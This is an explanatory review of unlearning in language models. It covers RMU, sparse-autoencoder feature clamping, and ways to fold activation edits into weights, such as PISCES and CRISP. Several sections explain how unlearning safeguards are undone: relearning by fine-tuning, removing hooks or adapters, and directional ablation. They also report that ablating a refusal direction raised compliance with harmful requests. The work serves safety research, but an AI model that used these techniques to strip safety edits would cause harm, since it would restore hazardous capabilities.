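# Turning sparse-autoencoder features into permanent weight edits for unlearning

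## Unlearning and sparse autoencoders before weight edits, to early 2025

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. Interest in it began with privacy law, which gives people a right to have their data erased. Language models added a safety motive, since a developer may want a chatbot that can teach biology but cannot help anyone build a pathogen. Ideally, the changed model would behave exactly like one trained from scratch without the unwanted texts. Retraining a large model for every deletion is far too expensive, so researchers alter the trained model instead.

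A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. It breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Some respond to hazardous topics, which suggests finding those features and suppressing them. The first researchers to try this suppressed the features while the model was running and left its weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. From May 2025, others used the features to decide how to change the weights.

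### The inside of a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer in turn takes as input and adds to. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward layer, or MLP, processes each token separately using thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the current vector and, when it fires, adds its own MLP vector, scaled by that number. These MLP vectors are part of the model's weights. The values computed as the model processes a given text, including the residual stream at any layer, are its activations. They change with the prompt, while the weights stay the same until someone edits them.

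### Unlearning by fine-tuning

Most unlearning methods need a forget set, which is text containing the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which is text containing knowledge to keep. For hazardous knowledge, the usual material comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The first version has 4,157 questions and the one that later papers use has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology. Each question has four options, so a model that has lost all the relevant knowledge should score 25%, the same as guessing. The questions are a proxy because they ask about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, to avoid publishing a manual. For biology, the forget set consists of scientific papers, and the retain set that worked best was ordinary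 Wikipedia text.

The method that nearly everyone compares against is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), from the same group. It is a form of fine-tuning, that is, further training of a finished model. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, write its loss, the quantity that the training pushes down, as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \in D_f}\left\| h_\theta^{(l)}(x_f) - c\,u \right\|_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x_r \in D_r}\left\| h_\theta^{(l)}(x_r) - h_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(l)}(x_r) \right\|_2^2 .$$

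Here $h_\theta^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ of the model in training, and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation of a frozen copy of the original. The unit vector $u$ has a random direction that stays fixed during training, and $c$ scales it. The first term is the average squared distance, over the forget set $D_f$, between the model's activations and the arbitrary point $cu$, so training moves the activations towards that point. The second term penalises drift from the original model on the retain set $D_r$, weighted by $\alpha$. The loss does not identify where in the weights the knowledge is stored.

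RMU does well by the benchmark's own measure. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. It scored 29.9% on the biology questions, down from 64.4%. Its score on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

But an average over 57 subjects can hide large drops in individual subjects. Li and colleagues tested CUT, RMU's forerunner, which had the same two-part loss but pushed activations along a computed direction instead of a random one. College biology scores held up, but virology and computer security scores dropped sharply. CUT therefore lacked specificity, which is how well an edit spares knowledge outside its target, especially harmless knowledge close to it. SAEs looked most promising on this problem, because introductory virology and weapons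 work might have different features.

Arditi and Chughtai (2024) raised a second worry about RMU in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. They looked at the activations and concluded that the method mostly floods the residual stream with "junk" whenever a prompt is hazardous. They then used directional ablation, which removes the component of an activation along one direction, to clear the junk. The model became mostly coherent again on hazardous prompts and recovered a significant part, but not all, of its old knowledge.

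### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Single neurons make poor units for this kind of work. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. An SAE is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, it computes

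$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

The input $x$ is one activation of the language model. The encoder, on the left, turns it into a list $f(x)$ of feature values, which is far longer than $x$ and nearly all zeros. Row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of feature $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its decoder direction $d_i$. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ form the dictionary. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds the activation by adding a bias to a weighted sum of a few of these columns: $\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$.

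The function $\sigma$ decides which features count as active. The simplest choice, ReLU, sets negative inputs to zero and passes positive ones through. Its trouble is that the input for an absent feature is often slightly positive. Lowering the bias gets rid of these false alarms, but it also shrinks the value of every feature that really is present. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold $\theta$ instead: $\sigma(z) = z$ above $\theta$ and $0$ below it. Training then minimises

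$$\| x - \hat{x} \|_2^2 + \lambda \| f(x) \|_0 ,$$

where the first part is the reconstruction error and the second counts the active features. A larger $\lambda$ buys a sparser description at the price of a less faithful one. Some part of $x$ always escapes the dictionary.

A feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ because they have different jobs. The decoder direction must resemble whatever the feature adds to the activation, while the encoder direction must distinguish the feature from its neighbours. For example, two features in a plane might have decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. If the first feature also used $d_1$ for detection, an activation holding only the second feature would set it off at 0.8 of full strength. The encoder direction $(1, -\tfrac{4}{3})$ still gives 1 on $d_1$ but gives 0 on $d_2$, and its cosine similarity with $d_1$ is only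 0.6. Bricken and colleagues saw encoder directions tilt away from neighbouring features in this way in trained SAEs, for instance among three features for different kinds of encoded text. In a comment published with their paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's two directions. Turning a feature into an edit therefore requires choosing which direction to use.

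### The first attempt: clamping features

*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) was the first study of SAEs for unlearning. It used two small Google chat models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it, and the biology part of WMDP.

Because random guessing is right a quarter of the time, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. The first model scored 44.0% overall, but only 172 of the 1,273 questions passed this filter. The filter was still imperfect, since on 39 of the 172 the model picked the right option every time even with the question deleted from the prompt.

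They intervened by clamping, which replaced a chosen feature's value with a fixed negative number $-c$ on every token where the feature was active and left it unchanged elsewhere. They began with one feature in the middle layer of gemma-2b-it, number 9163, which responds to text about natural selection, mutation and fitness. Their test question was about antibiotic resistance in bats, and the correct answer was A.

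Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still chose A with a probability above 0.99. Clamping at $-5$ changed little. Between $-10$ and $-15$ the probability of A began to fall, and by about $-20$ the model chose C with a probability above 0.99. Accuracy on unrelated exam questions stayed steady for clamps down to $-30$. The unlearning was incomplete even on this one question, since the model answered incorrectly in only 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer choices.

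The study does not definitively explain why setting the feature to zero had so little effect, but the SAE equations suggest a possible reason. Zeroing a feature subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the activation, but the other active features, along with whatever the dictionary misses, can still carry the same information. Clamping the feature to $-c$ subtracts $(f_i + c)\,d_i$. The highest value of this feature on the biology texts was 10.88, so zeroing subtracts at most about 11 times $d_i$, while a clamp at $-20$ subtracts up to about 31 times $d_i$ and pushes the activation well past the point where the feature is absent.

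For broader unlearning, Farrell and colleagues moved to gemma-2-2b-it and a public SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 3. They discarded features that were active on more than 1% of retain tokens, ranked the rest by how often they fired on the forget set, and clamped the top 10, 20 or 50. This could lower the biology score as far as RMU did. Clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated exam questions more than RMU did, but it seemed to do less damage to the prediction of ordinary web text, where clamping 10 features did better than clamping 20 or 50. They concluded that either SAEs or the intervention would have to improve considerably. The unrelated questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing. None of these subjects is close to virology, so the study hardly tested whether clamping spares knowledge closely related to what it removes.

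One control kept the encoder as a detector but clamped a random other feature each time a chosen feature fired. If the content of the features matters, this should make unlearning much worse. It did in gemma-2-2b-it, but in gemma-2b-it the random features worked about as well as the chosen ones. There, the method looks a lot like RMU, which also pushes activations in a random direction, but with a better detector for when to intervene.

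Two papers in early 2025 kept clamping but refined the conditions for applying it. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, raised the activation threshold and, in one version, clamped a single refusal-related feature whenever a biology feature fired. This lowered gemma-2-2b's WMDP biology score from 58.6% to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% for RMU, but cut accuracy on general questions by about four points, while RMU caused no loss. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, clamped only when an unusually high share of the prompt's tokens activated hazardous features. On questions the original model always got right, their method scored 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for the original clamping method, with general accuracy above 99% for all three.

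### Who holds the weights

All of these methods rely on an inference-time hook, a piece of code that alters activations while the model runs. Users cannot reach the hook if a company keeps the model on its own servers, as Muhamed and colleagues assumed. Once the weights are public, anyone can load them without the hook and recover the original model. Khoriaty and colleagues called removing the hook "trivial". Farrell and colleagues acknowledged that the knowledge was still in the weights and suggested changing the weights directly as future work.

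Changing the weights does not guarantee that knowledge is removed, because RMU changes them too and its effect had already proved easy to undo. The standard check is a relearning test, which fine-tunes the edited model on related text that lacks the test answers and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) developed a strict version of this test. They collected facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and split them at random into groups T and V. After unlearning both groups, they retrained the model on T alone and tested it on V. Since T contains no information about V, a jump in the score on V suggests that the knowledge had remained in the weights. They reported the result as a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after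 retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining.

The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They tested RMU and two other fine-tuning methods at strengths that reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% in every case. To check that the procedure does not simply teach the answers, the experiments also included a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays. It reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T.

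Fine-tuning on very little data can be enough to reverse unlearning. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr-7B on ten texts from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material by design, and the model's biology score rose from 29.9% back to 61.6%. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) got harmful output from an unlearned model by retraining it on public medical articles.

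Results of this kind depend on keeping the answers out of the retraining text. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, showed that some evaluations give the model substantial new information, so a recovered score may only reflect new learning. The test can also miss facts that remain in the model. Deeb and Roger point out that retraining on T might not bring back V if the edit hid each fact in a different part of the model.

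## When a change to activations can be written into the weights

A model's layers consist largely of matrix multiplications, and editing a matrix can sometimes reproduce the change that an inference-time hook makes to activations, so the model behaves the same without the hook. Weight edits can exactly reproduce removing a direction or adding a constant vector, but not clamping a feature. The weight-editing methods of 2025 work around this limitation.

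### Removing a direction

Let $h$ be the residual stream at one token and $d$ a direction of length 1. In symbols, directional ablation is

$$h' = h - (d^\top h)\,d = (I - d d^\top)\,h .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The formula has no condition, so the same matrix multiplies every activation, whatever the text is about.

Attention layers and MLPs both finish by multiplying their internal values $x$ by an output matrix $W$ and adding the result to the residual stream. Ablating that contribution gives

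$$(I - dd^\top)(Wx) = \big[(I - dd^\top)W\big]\,x = W'x ,$$

so replacing $W$ with $W'$ has the same effect as the hook. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, used this derivation to make chat models refuse fewer harmless requests. They point out that $W'$ has the same dimensions as $W$, so the edited model needs no extra memory or time.

The edit must cover everything that writes to the stream. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists the output matrices of the attention layers and MLPs, the token embedding matrix and the positional embedding matrix, which some models lack. Any bias vectors in these layers need the same projection. After that, no layer can write along $d$ to the stream, and the edited model matches one with an ablation hook at every layer. The edit also discards the values $d^\top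 W$, which determined what the layer wrote along $d$. Since $d^\top W' = 0$, they cannot be recovered from $W'$ alone.

The same algebra also applies to matrices that read from the stream. Such a matrix computes $Wh$, and replacing $W$ with $W(I - dd^\top)$ makes it insensitive to $d$. *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (Facchiano, Saravalle et al., 2025) folds a projection of this kind into video generators to suppress concepts such as nudity, using a direction estimated from five pairs of prompts.

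Most language models normalise the stream before a layer reads it, dividing $h$ by its length and rescaling each coordinate. An ablation of the normalised vector can be folded exactly into the matrices that come next, but an ablation of the raw stream can be folded in only approximately, because removing a component shortens $h$ and so changes the number that the normalisation divides by.

### What a partial edit leaves behind

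Editing only the layers where the knowledge seems to sit can leave part of a direction $d$ in the residual stream, because the stream is a running sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Suppose the stream's component along $d$ at some layer is 10, with 2 from the token embedding, 3 from the attention layers and 5 from the MLPs. Projecting $d$ out of the MLPs alone leaves 5, which is still available to every later layer.

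*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a layer computes $x + W_2F(x)$, changing $W_2$ alters what the layer adds but not the $x$ that passes straight through. In a small Llama model, the MLP output was only 40–70% as large as the full layer output. A hook on the residual stream removes a component whichever layer added it, whereas an edited layer could cancel an earlier layer's contribution only by adding its opposite.

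This matters for unlearning because the leading methods edit MLP layers. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that these methods therefore miss knowledge held in the token embeddings, and find that editing the embeddings as well makes the knowledge harder to relearn. Edits to the weights that read a feature can have a similar problem. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) describes removing an SAE feature's direction from one matrix in each of three attention heads. The edits were less effective in larger models, where more heads responded to the feature.

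In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tried to remove a small set of directions that carried a reckless persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model. Nadaf projected the directions out of matrices that write to the residual stream, then extracted the persona's directions again from the edited model. About 97% of what emerged lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. Injecting the persona at run time also triggered bad behaviour at the same dose as before, though this is less surprising because the edit left the matrices that read from the stream intact. Unedited routes may not fully explain these results, since Nadaf also reports that the directions removed from the weights overlapped with the misalignment direction only about as much as chance would predict.

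### Adding a constant

Another common hook adds a fixed vector, $h' = h + c$. If the layer before the hook computes $Wx + b$, the new bias is $b + c$. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, note that modern language models often have no bias terms, so this edit may require adding one.

Ablation and constant shifts are both affine, meaning they multiply by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector: $h' = Mh + c$. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) gives the general method for writing such changes into a layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$. If the layer writes $h$, its new weights are $MW$ and its new bias is $Mb + c$. If it reads $h$, its new weights are $WM$ and its new bias is $b + Wc$. The result is an ordinary model file that runs without hooks.

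A map can be folded into a linear layer if and only if it is affine. Zhu and Khalili apply this condition to hooks that score how strongly an activation expresses a concept, then push the activation in the direction that changes the score fastest. The push is affine only if the score is a polynomial of degree two or less. With a quadratic score, the push can vary with the activation, unlike a constant shift, but only through one fixed matrix, so it cannot follow a rule such as "act only above this threshold".

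Without such a rule, an edit also affects harmless text. A constant shift moves every activation by the same amount, including those with no trace of the target. Facchiano and colleagues therefore chose projection over subtraction, since projection leaves an activation unchanged if it has no component along $d$. However, harmless activations often do have a component along $d$, so projection changes them too.

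### Overlapping directions

In a two-dimensional example, a hazardous feature has the decoder direction $d = (1, 0)$ and a benign one has $b = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1, and their overlap is $d^\top b = 0.6$. Ablating $d$ everywhere turns $b$ into $(0, 0.8)$. This reduces the benign feature's squared length by 36%, from 1 to 0.64, even in texts that never mention the hazard.

One remedy is to ablate only the part of $d$ that is perpendicular to $b$, which is $(0.8, -0.6)$ when scaled to length 1. This leaves the benign feature $b$ unchanged but removes $d$ only partly. Ablation turns $d$ into $(0.36, 0.48)$, which still has 36% of its original squared length.

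Wang and colleagues saw both effects in Llama-2-7B-chat. To stop the model from refusing harmless requests that only sound dangerous, they ablated a direction associated with those refusals. Compliance with a set of such requests rose from 14.8% to 100%, but compliance with harmful requests also rose, from 2.3% to 46.1%, because the direction overlapped with the one for justified refusals. When they made the first direction perpendicular to the second, compliance with harmful requests fell to 3.1%, but compliance with the harmless ones also fell, to 65.6%.

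A better choice of affine map can reduce the damage but does not eliminate the trade-off. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) analyse projecting out the difference between the average activations with and without a concept. They prove that, among affine maps that remove every linear correlation with the concept, this projection changes the activations least on average if the activations have mean zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance. Real activations do not meet these conditions, but an existing formula called LEACE gives the optimal map for them from the measured correlations. That map is also affine, so it too folds into the weights. Because it minimises only the average change, it does not guarantee that a particular benign feature close to the target will be preserved.

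### Why clamping does not fold

SAE hooks avoid much of this damage by acting only when a feature fires. In the plane above, suppose the hazardous feature has the encoder direction $e = (1, -0.75)$ and no bias, so its value is $f(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e^\top h)$. Its value on $b$ alone is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, so the hook does nothing. Its value is 2 on $2d + b = (2.6, 0.8)$, an activation containing two units of the hazardous feature and one of the benign feature. The hook then subtracts $2d$, which leaves $(0.6, 0.8) = b$.

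How well this works in a real model depends on how cleanly its features separate the text to be forgotten from the text to be retained. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, 2026) measured this separation in models trained on fictional author biographies. The GPT-2 Large measurement used the 2,048 features most specific to an author to be forgotten. With a dictionary of about 4,000 features, 90% of these features that were active on either the forget or the retain texts were active on both. With a dictionary of about 64,000, 47% were. The count includes even very weak activity, so it overstates how often a hook with a sensible threshold would misfire.

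The gate that leaves the benign feature unchanged also prevents the edit from being folded into the weights. An affine map always sends the midpoint of two points to the midpoint of their images. Zeroing the hazardous feature sends $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and leaves $(-2, 0)$ where it is, since the feature is off there. An affine map that did both would send their midpoint, $(0, 0)$, to $(-1, 0)$, but zeroing leaves it at $(0, 0)$. No matrix and bias can therefore reproduce the hook. Clamping to a negative value has the same problem and also adds a sudden jump.

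Dropping the ReLU would make the edit linear, $h' = (I - d e^\top)h$, so it could be folded into the weights. This edit still treats $d$ and $b$ correctly, but it can alter unrelated activations. For example, a third feature with the direction $(0, 1)$ has a product of $-0.75$ with $e$, so the linear edit turns it into $(0.75, 1)$, adding some of the hazard direction. The ReLU would set the negative value to zero and leave the activation unchanged. An SAE has far more features than the stream has dimensions, so an encoder direction usually cannot be perpendicular to all the other decoder directions, and the encoder needs the threshold to suppress the resulting false signals.

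### Adding a hidden unit

A neural network can implement a gate if it has a neuron to do it. For an SAE with ReLU features, zeroing feature $i$ means computing

$$h' = h - \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^\top h + b_i)\,d_i ,$$

where $b_i$ is now the feature's encoder bias. The subtracted term is a single hidden unit, with the encoder direction as its input weights and the negative decoder direction as its output weights. Apart from the bias, it has the form of the small nonlinear adapters that Adila and colleagues describe, $W_2\,\phi(W_1h)$, in which $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. The part of $h$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct passes through unharmed.

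This unit reproduces the hook that zeroes the feature, which had no noticeable effect when Farrell and colleagues tried it on their test question. Lengthening the output vector would help. If the unit writes $-(1 + m)\,d_i$, the feature's value goes from $f$ to $-mf$. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of robot-control models, gives the general formula for this kind of rescaling. Farrell and colleagues found that negative scaling unlearned about as well as clamping but had more side effects, especially with several features at once. Clamping to a fixed $-c$ needs a step that switches on at full size as soon as the feature fires. One ReLU unit cannot make a step, but a pair of steep ones can approximate it. JumpReLU features need a step even for zeroing.

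A standard model also has no existing place for the extra unit. An SAE trained on the residual stream takes the raw vector as input, while an MLP neuron takes the normalised one. If the unit were added to the next MLP, the attention layer before that MLP would still receive the unedited stream. And most current models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron computes a product, $\phi(w_g^\top h)\,(w_u^\top h)$, so a plain ReLU unit does not fit among them. The edit would in effect be a small new layer, which ordinary software for running the model is not written to handle. Anyone who noticed the layer could delete it and recover the original model, so storing the gate as weights would not make the edit permanent. Hatua and colleagues leave open how to put feature suppression back into a layer with the original architecture.

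### Three routes to a permanent edit

Since the hook itself will not fold, researchers kept the features and gave up the exact intervention. They did so in three ways.

PISCES (Gur-Arieh et al.) applies the SAE to the MLP weight vectors instead of the activations. It expresses a vector in terms of features, changes the unwanted features and converts the result back into weights. The features determine which vectors to change rather than which tokens to act on, so an edit also affects harmless text if the vector's neuron fires on it. Each conversion introduces a small error, so PISCES edits only the vectors in which the target features are strong, and it does not edit attention or embeddings.

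SSPU, from *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025), restricts where fine-tuning may move the weights. It uses features to define a subspace relevant to the forget set. Training then pushes activations on the forget set out of that subspace while keeping the weight updates within it. Because the subspace combines many features without a separate threshold for each, training can also damage benign knowledge that overlaps with it, much as in the two-dimensional example.

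*CRISP* (Concept Removal via Interpretable Sparse Projections; Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses the SAE only to choose the features and compute the training loss. Fine-tuning lowers the chosen features on hazardous texts and holds activations steady on benign ones. The model can use its own nonlinear layers to tell the two kinds of text apart, so in principle it can learn something like the gate. However, CRISP doesn't control how the weights achieve this. The loss falls whenever the encoder stops detecting a feature, whether the model has lost the knowledge or now represents it in a form the encoder misses. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some information may persist.

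Adila and colleagues compared small changes to an MLP's weights with small shifts in its activations, and the two match only to first order, so the match is close only while both stay small. Clamping a feature at $-20$ is a large shift, which is a general reason not to expect fine-tuning to copy a clamping hook closely.

### Adapters that anyone can remove

How a developer distributes a fine-tuned edit also affects whether it lasts. CRISP trains with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes $Wx + BAx$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together have about 66,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in $W$.

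Developers often ship such an adapter as a separate file alongside the original $W$. A user can then restore the removed knowledge by leaving the adapter out, which is as easy as removing a hook. To make the edit persistent, the developer must compute $W' = W + BA$, release only $W'$, and keep $B$ and $A$ private. The merged weights produce the same outputs as the separate adapter up to rounding, and a user cannot separate $W$ from $BA$ without further information.

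A copy of the original model supplies that information. Gemma and Llama, the model families in the CRISP experiments, are already public, so anyone can download the unedited weights instead of the merged version. Merging protects knowledge only if the developer has never released the unedited model.

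## Rewriting neuron output vectors in feature coordinates: PISCES, May 2025

PISCES (Precise In-parameter Suppression for Concept EraSure) edits MLP vectors through their SAE features and needs no fine-tuning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested it mostly on everyday concepts such as golf and Harry Potter. It suppressed these concepts well, did little damage elsewhere and resisted relearning better than competing methods, although retraining still restored accuracy to more than half its original level. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use PISCES as their example of concept erasure in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety that shares two authors with the PISCES paper.

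### Applying an SAE to a single neuron's vector

PISCES is designed to change only part of each MLP vector. A single neuron often serves several unrelated concepts, so deleting its whole vector to remove one concept can damage the others.

It can do this because an MLP layer's output is a weighted sum. If neuron $i$ fires with strength $a_i$ and has the MLP vector $v_i$, the layer adds

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

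to the residual stream. An SAE trained on these outputs works in the same space as the vectors, so it can take a vector as input in place of an output.

PISCES converts a vector into features by multiplying it by the SAE's encoder matrix. Let $e_j$ be the encoder direction of feature $j$, and let $m_{ij} = e_j^\top v_i$ be the feature's value on vector $i$. Then

$$e_j^\top\, \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, m_{ij} .$$

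Before any bias or threshold, a feature's score on a layer output is the sum of its values on the individual neurons' output vectors, each weighted by how strongly that neuron fires. A vector with a high $m_{ij}$ adds a lot to feature $j$'s score whenever its neuron fires.

The argument is weaker for the conversion back into weights. The general PISCES framework assumes that the conversion into features can be reversed exactly, but an SAE's reconstruction only approximates its input. The SAE was also trained to reconstruct whole outputs, each a blend of thousands of vectors, which doesn't ensure that it reconstructs a single vector well.

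### Choosing features by the words they promote

Farrell and colleagues chose features by the texts that activate them. PISCES instead chooses them by their effect on the model's output, which it estimates with vocabulary projection. This technique multiplies a feature's decoder direction $d_j$ by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token. The feature makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely and the lowest-scoring ones less likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose this approach because earlier work had found that it better predicts how a feature affects what the model writes.

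For the culture of Greece, PISCES ranked the words in the Wikipedia article by how distinctive they were and started its token list with the hand-picked words "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens". A program added variants and similar tokens, such as "Athenian" and the German "Griechenland", then searched the SAEs of all layers for features whose projected tokens included more than four from this list.

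A person checked the candidates, which typically took less than a minute. One feature, whose example tokens were all forms of "Greek" and "Greece", passed. Another, which also promoted "Italians", "Spaniards" and "Egyptians", failed because it seemed to represent nationalities in general. The researchers then dropped any feature whose removal significantly lowered the score on a validation portion of MMLU. This screening partly accounts for the good MMLU results reported below, although they come from separate test questions.

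Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that vocabulary projection is less reliable in early layers. It can also miss features that help the model recognise a concept without directly promoting the concept's words. The selection therefore favours features close to the model's output.

### Rewriting one vector

PISCES has two main settings, $\tau$ for how many vectors to edit and $\mu$ for how strongly to edit them. For each chosen feature $j$, it finds the highest value on any MLP vector, $M_j = \max_i m_{ij}$. It edits vector $i$ if

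$$m_{ij} \ge \tau M_j ,$$

and in the basic case it replaces the coefficient $m_{ij}$ with $-\mu M_j$. The other coefficients stay the same unless they belong to another chosen feature that passes its own threshold. Multiplying the new list of coefficients by the decoder matrix gives the edited vector, which overwrites the old one.

Suppose a Harry Potter feature has a maximum coefficient of 5, and one vector has a coefficient of 4 on it. With $\tau = 0.5$, the threshold is 2.5, so PISCES edits this vector but would ignore one with a coefficient of 2. With $\mu = 1$, the edit changes the coefficient from 4 to $-5$.

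Suppose the neuron's whole output vector is $(4, 3, 0.5)$. The first axis is the decoder direction of the Harry Potter feature, the second is that of a feature for British place names, and the third is something the SAE fails to capture. The SAE reconstructs the vector as $(4, 3, 0)$, and the edit changes this to $(-5, 3, 0)$. When the neuron fires at strength 2, it writes $(8, 6, 1)$ before the edit and $(-10, 6, 0)$ after it. The edit preserves the place-name component, reverses the sign of the Harry Potter component, and unintentionally removes the third component.

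The actual edits were much stronger. Gur-Arieh and colleagues searched values of $\mu$ from 4 to 50, which would make the new coefficient in this example between $-20$ and $-250$. Such an edit leaves the concept's direction in the weights, but with the opposite sign and a magnitude many times larger.

A larger edit also has a larger effect on harmless text that activates the neuron, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues say the changes "activate only when the concept is invoked". If the neuron in the example fires at only 0.1 on an unrelated sentence, it adds 0.4 of the Harry Potter direction before the edit and between $-2$ and $-25$ after it. The edit is therefore selective only if the neuron barely fires on other subjects.

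### Signs and reconstruction errors

Some neurons have negative activations, which reverse the direction of their output vectors. If such a neuron's vector has a positive Harry Potter coefficient, the neuron suppresses Harry Potter, and making the coefficient negative would cause it to promote the concept instead. A feature can also make its concept's words less likely rather than more likely.

PISCES handles both cases by setting the new coefficient to

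$$-(s_j\, s_i)\,\mu M_j .$$

Here $s_j$ is $1$ if the feature promotes the concept and $-1$ if it suppresses it, and $s_i$ is the sign of the neuron's activation on most of the forget set. This rule gets the direction right in most cases, but a neuron whose activation can take either sign will still push towards the concept when it has the less common sign.

PISCES has no comparable correction for reconstruction error. For a vector with one chosen feature and the basic sign, the total change is

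$$\bar v_i - v_i = -(m_{ij} + \mu M_j)\,d_j \;-\; (v_i - \hat v_i),$$

where $\hat v_i$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the original vector. The first part is the intended edit, and the second discards whatever the SAE missed. Only the threshold $\tau$ limits the harm, because vectors below it keep their original values.

Subtracting only the concept's part from the original vector would avoid the problem, because the unexplained remainder would stay in place. Suslik and colleagues edit token embeddings this way. In the example above, it would give $(-5, 3, 0.5)$.

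### The comparison with other methods

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts, one at a time, from Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-it, two open chat models with public SAEs for every MLP layer. Five came from the ConceptVectors benchmark: Ancient Rome, the Republic of Ireland, the culture of Greece, golf and baseball. Another five were sensitive topics: guns, gambling, cannabis, pornography and uranium. The last was Harry Potter, a common test case in unlearning research.

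The researchers compared PISCES with RMU, ELM, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. ELM trains a LoRA adapter using the model's own output probabilities. MEMIT and AlphaEdit were designed to change individual facts, each stated as a subject, a relation and an object, so erasing a concept with them means listing every fact that involves it. For each combination of method, concept and model, the researchers tried 100 configurations on validation questions, chose the one that best balanced erasure, specificity and coherent writing, and tested it on new questions.

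The researchers tested each concept with 50 easy open questions written by another language model. A third model judged the answers, and a comparison with three human annotators on 120 questions supported using it as the judge. To test specificity, the researchers asked about similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter, and also used MMLU.

All scores below are percentages of the original model's score. The last column gives accuracy on the erased concept after retraining on related text.

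| Model | Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | MMLU | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Llama | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
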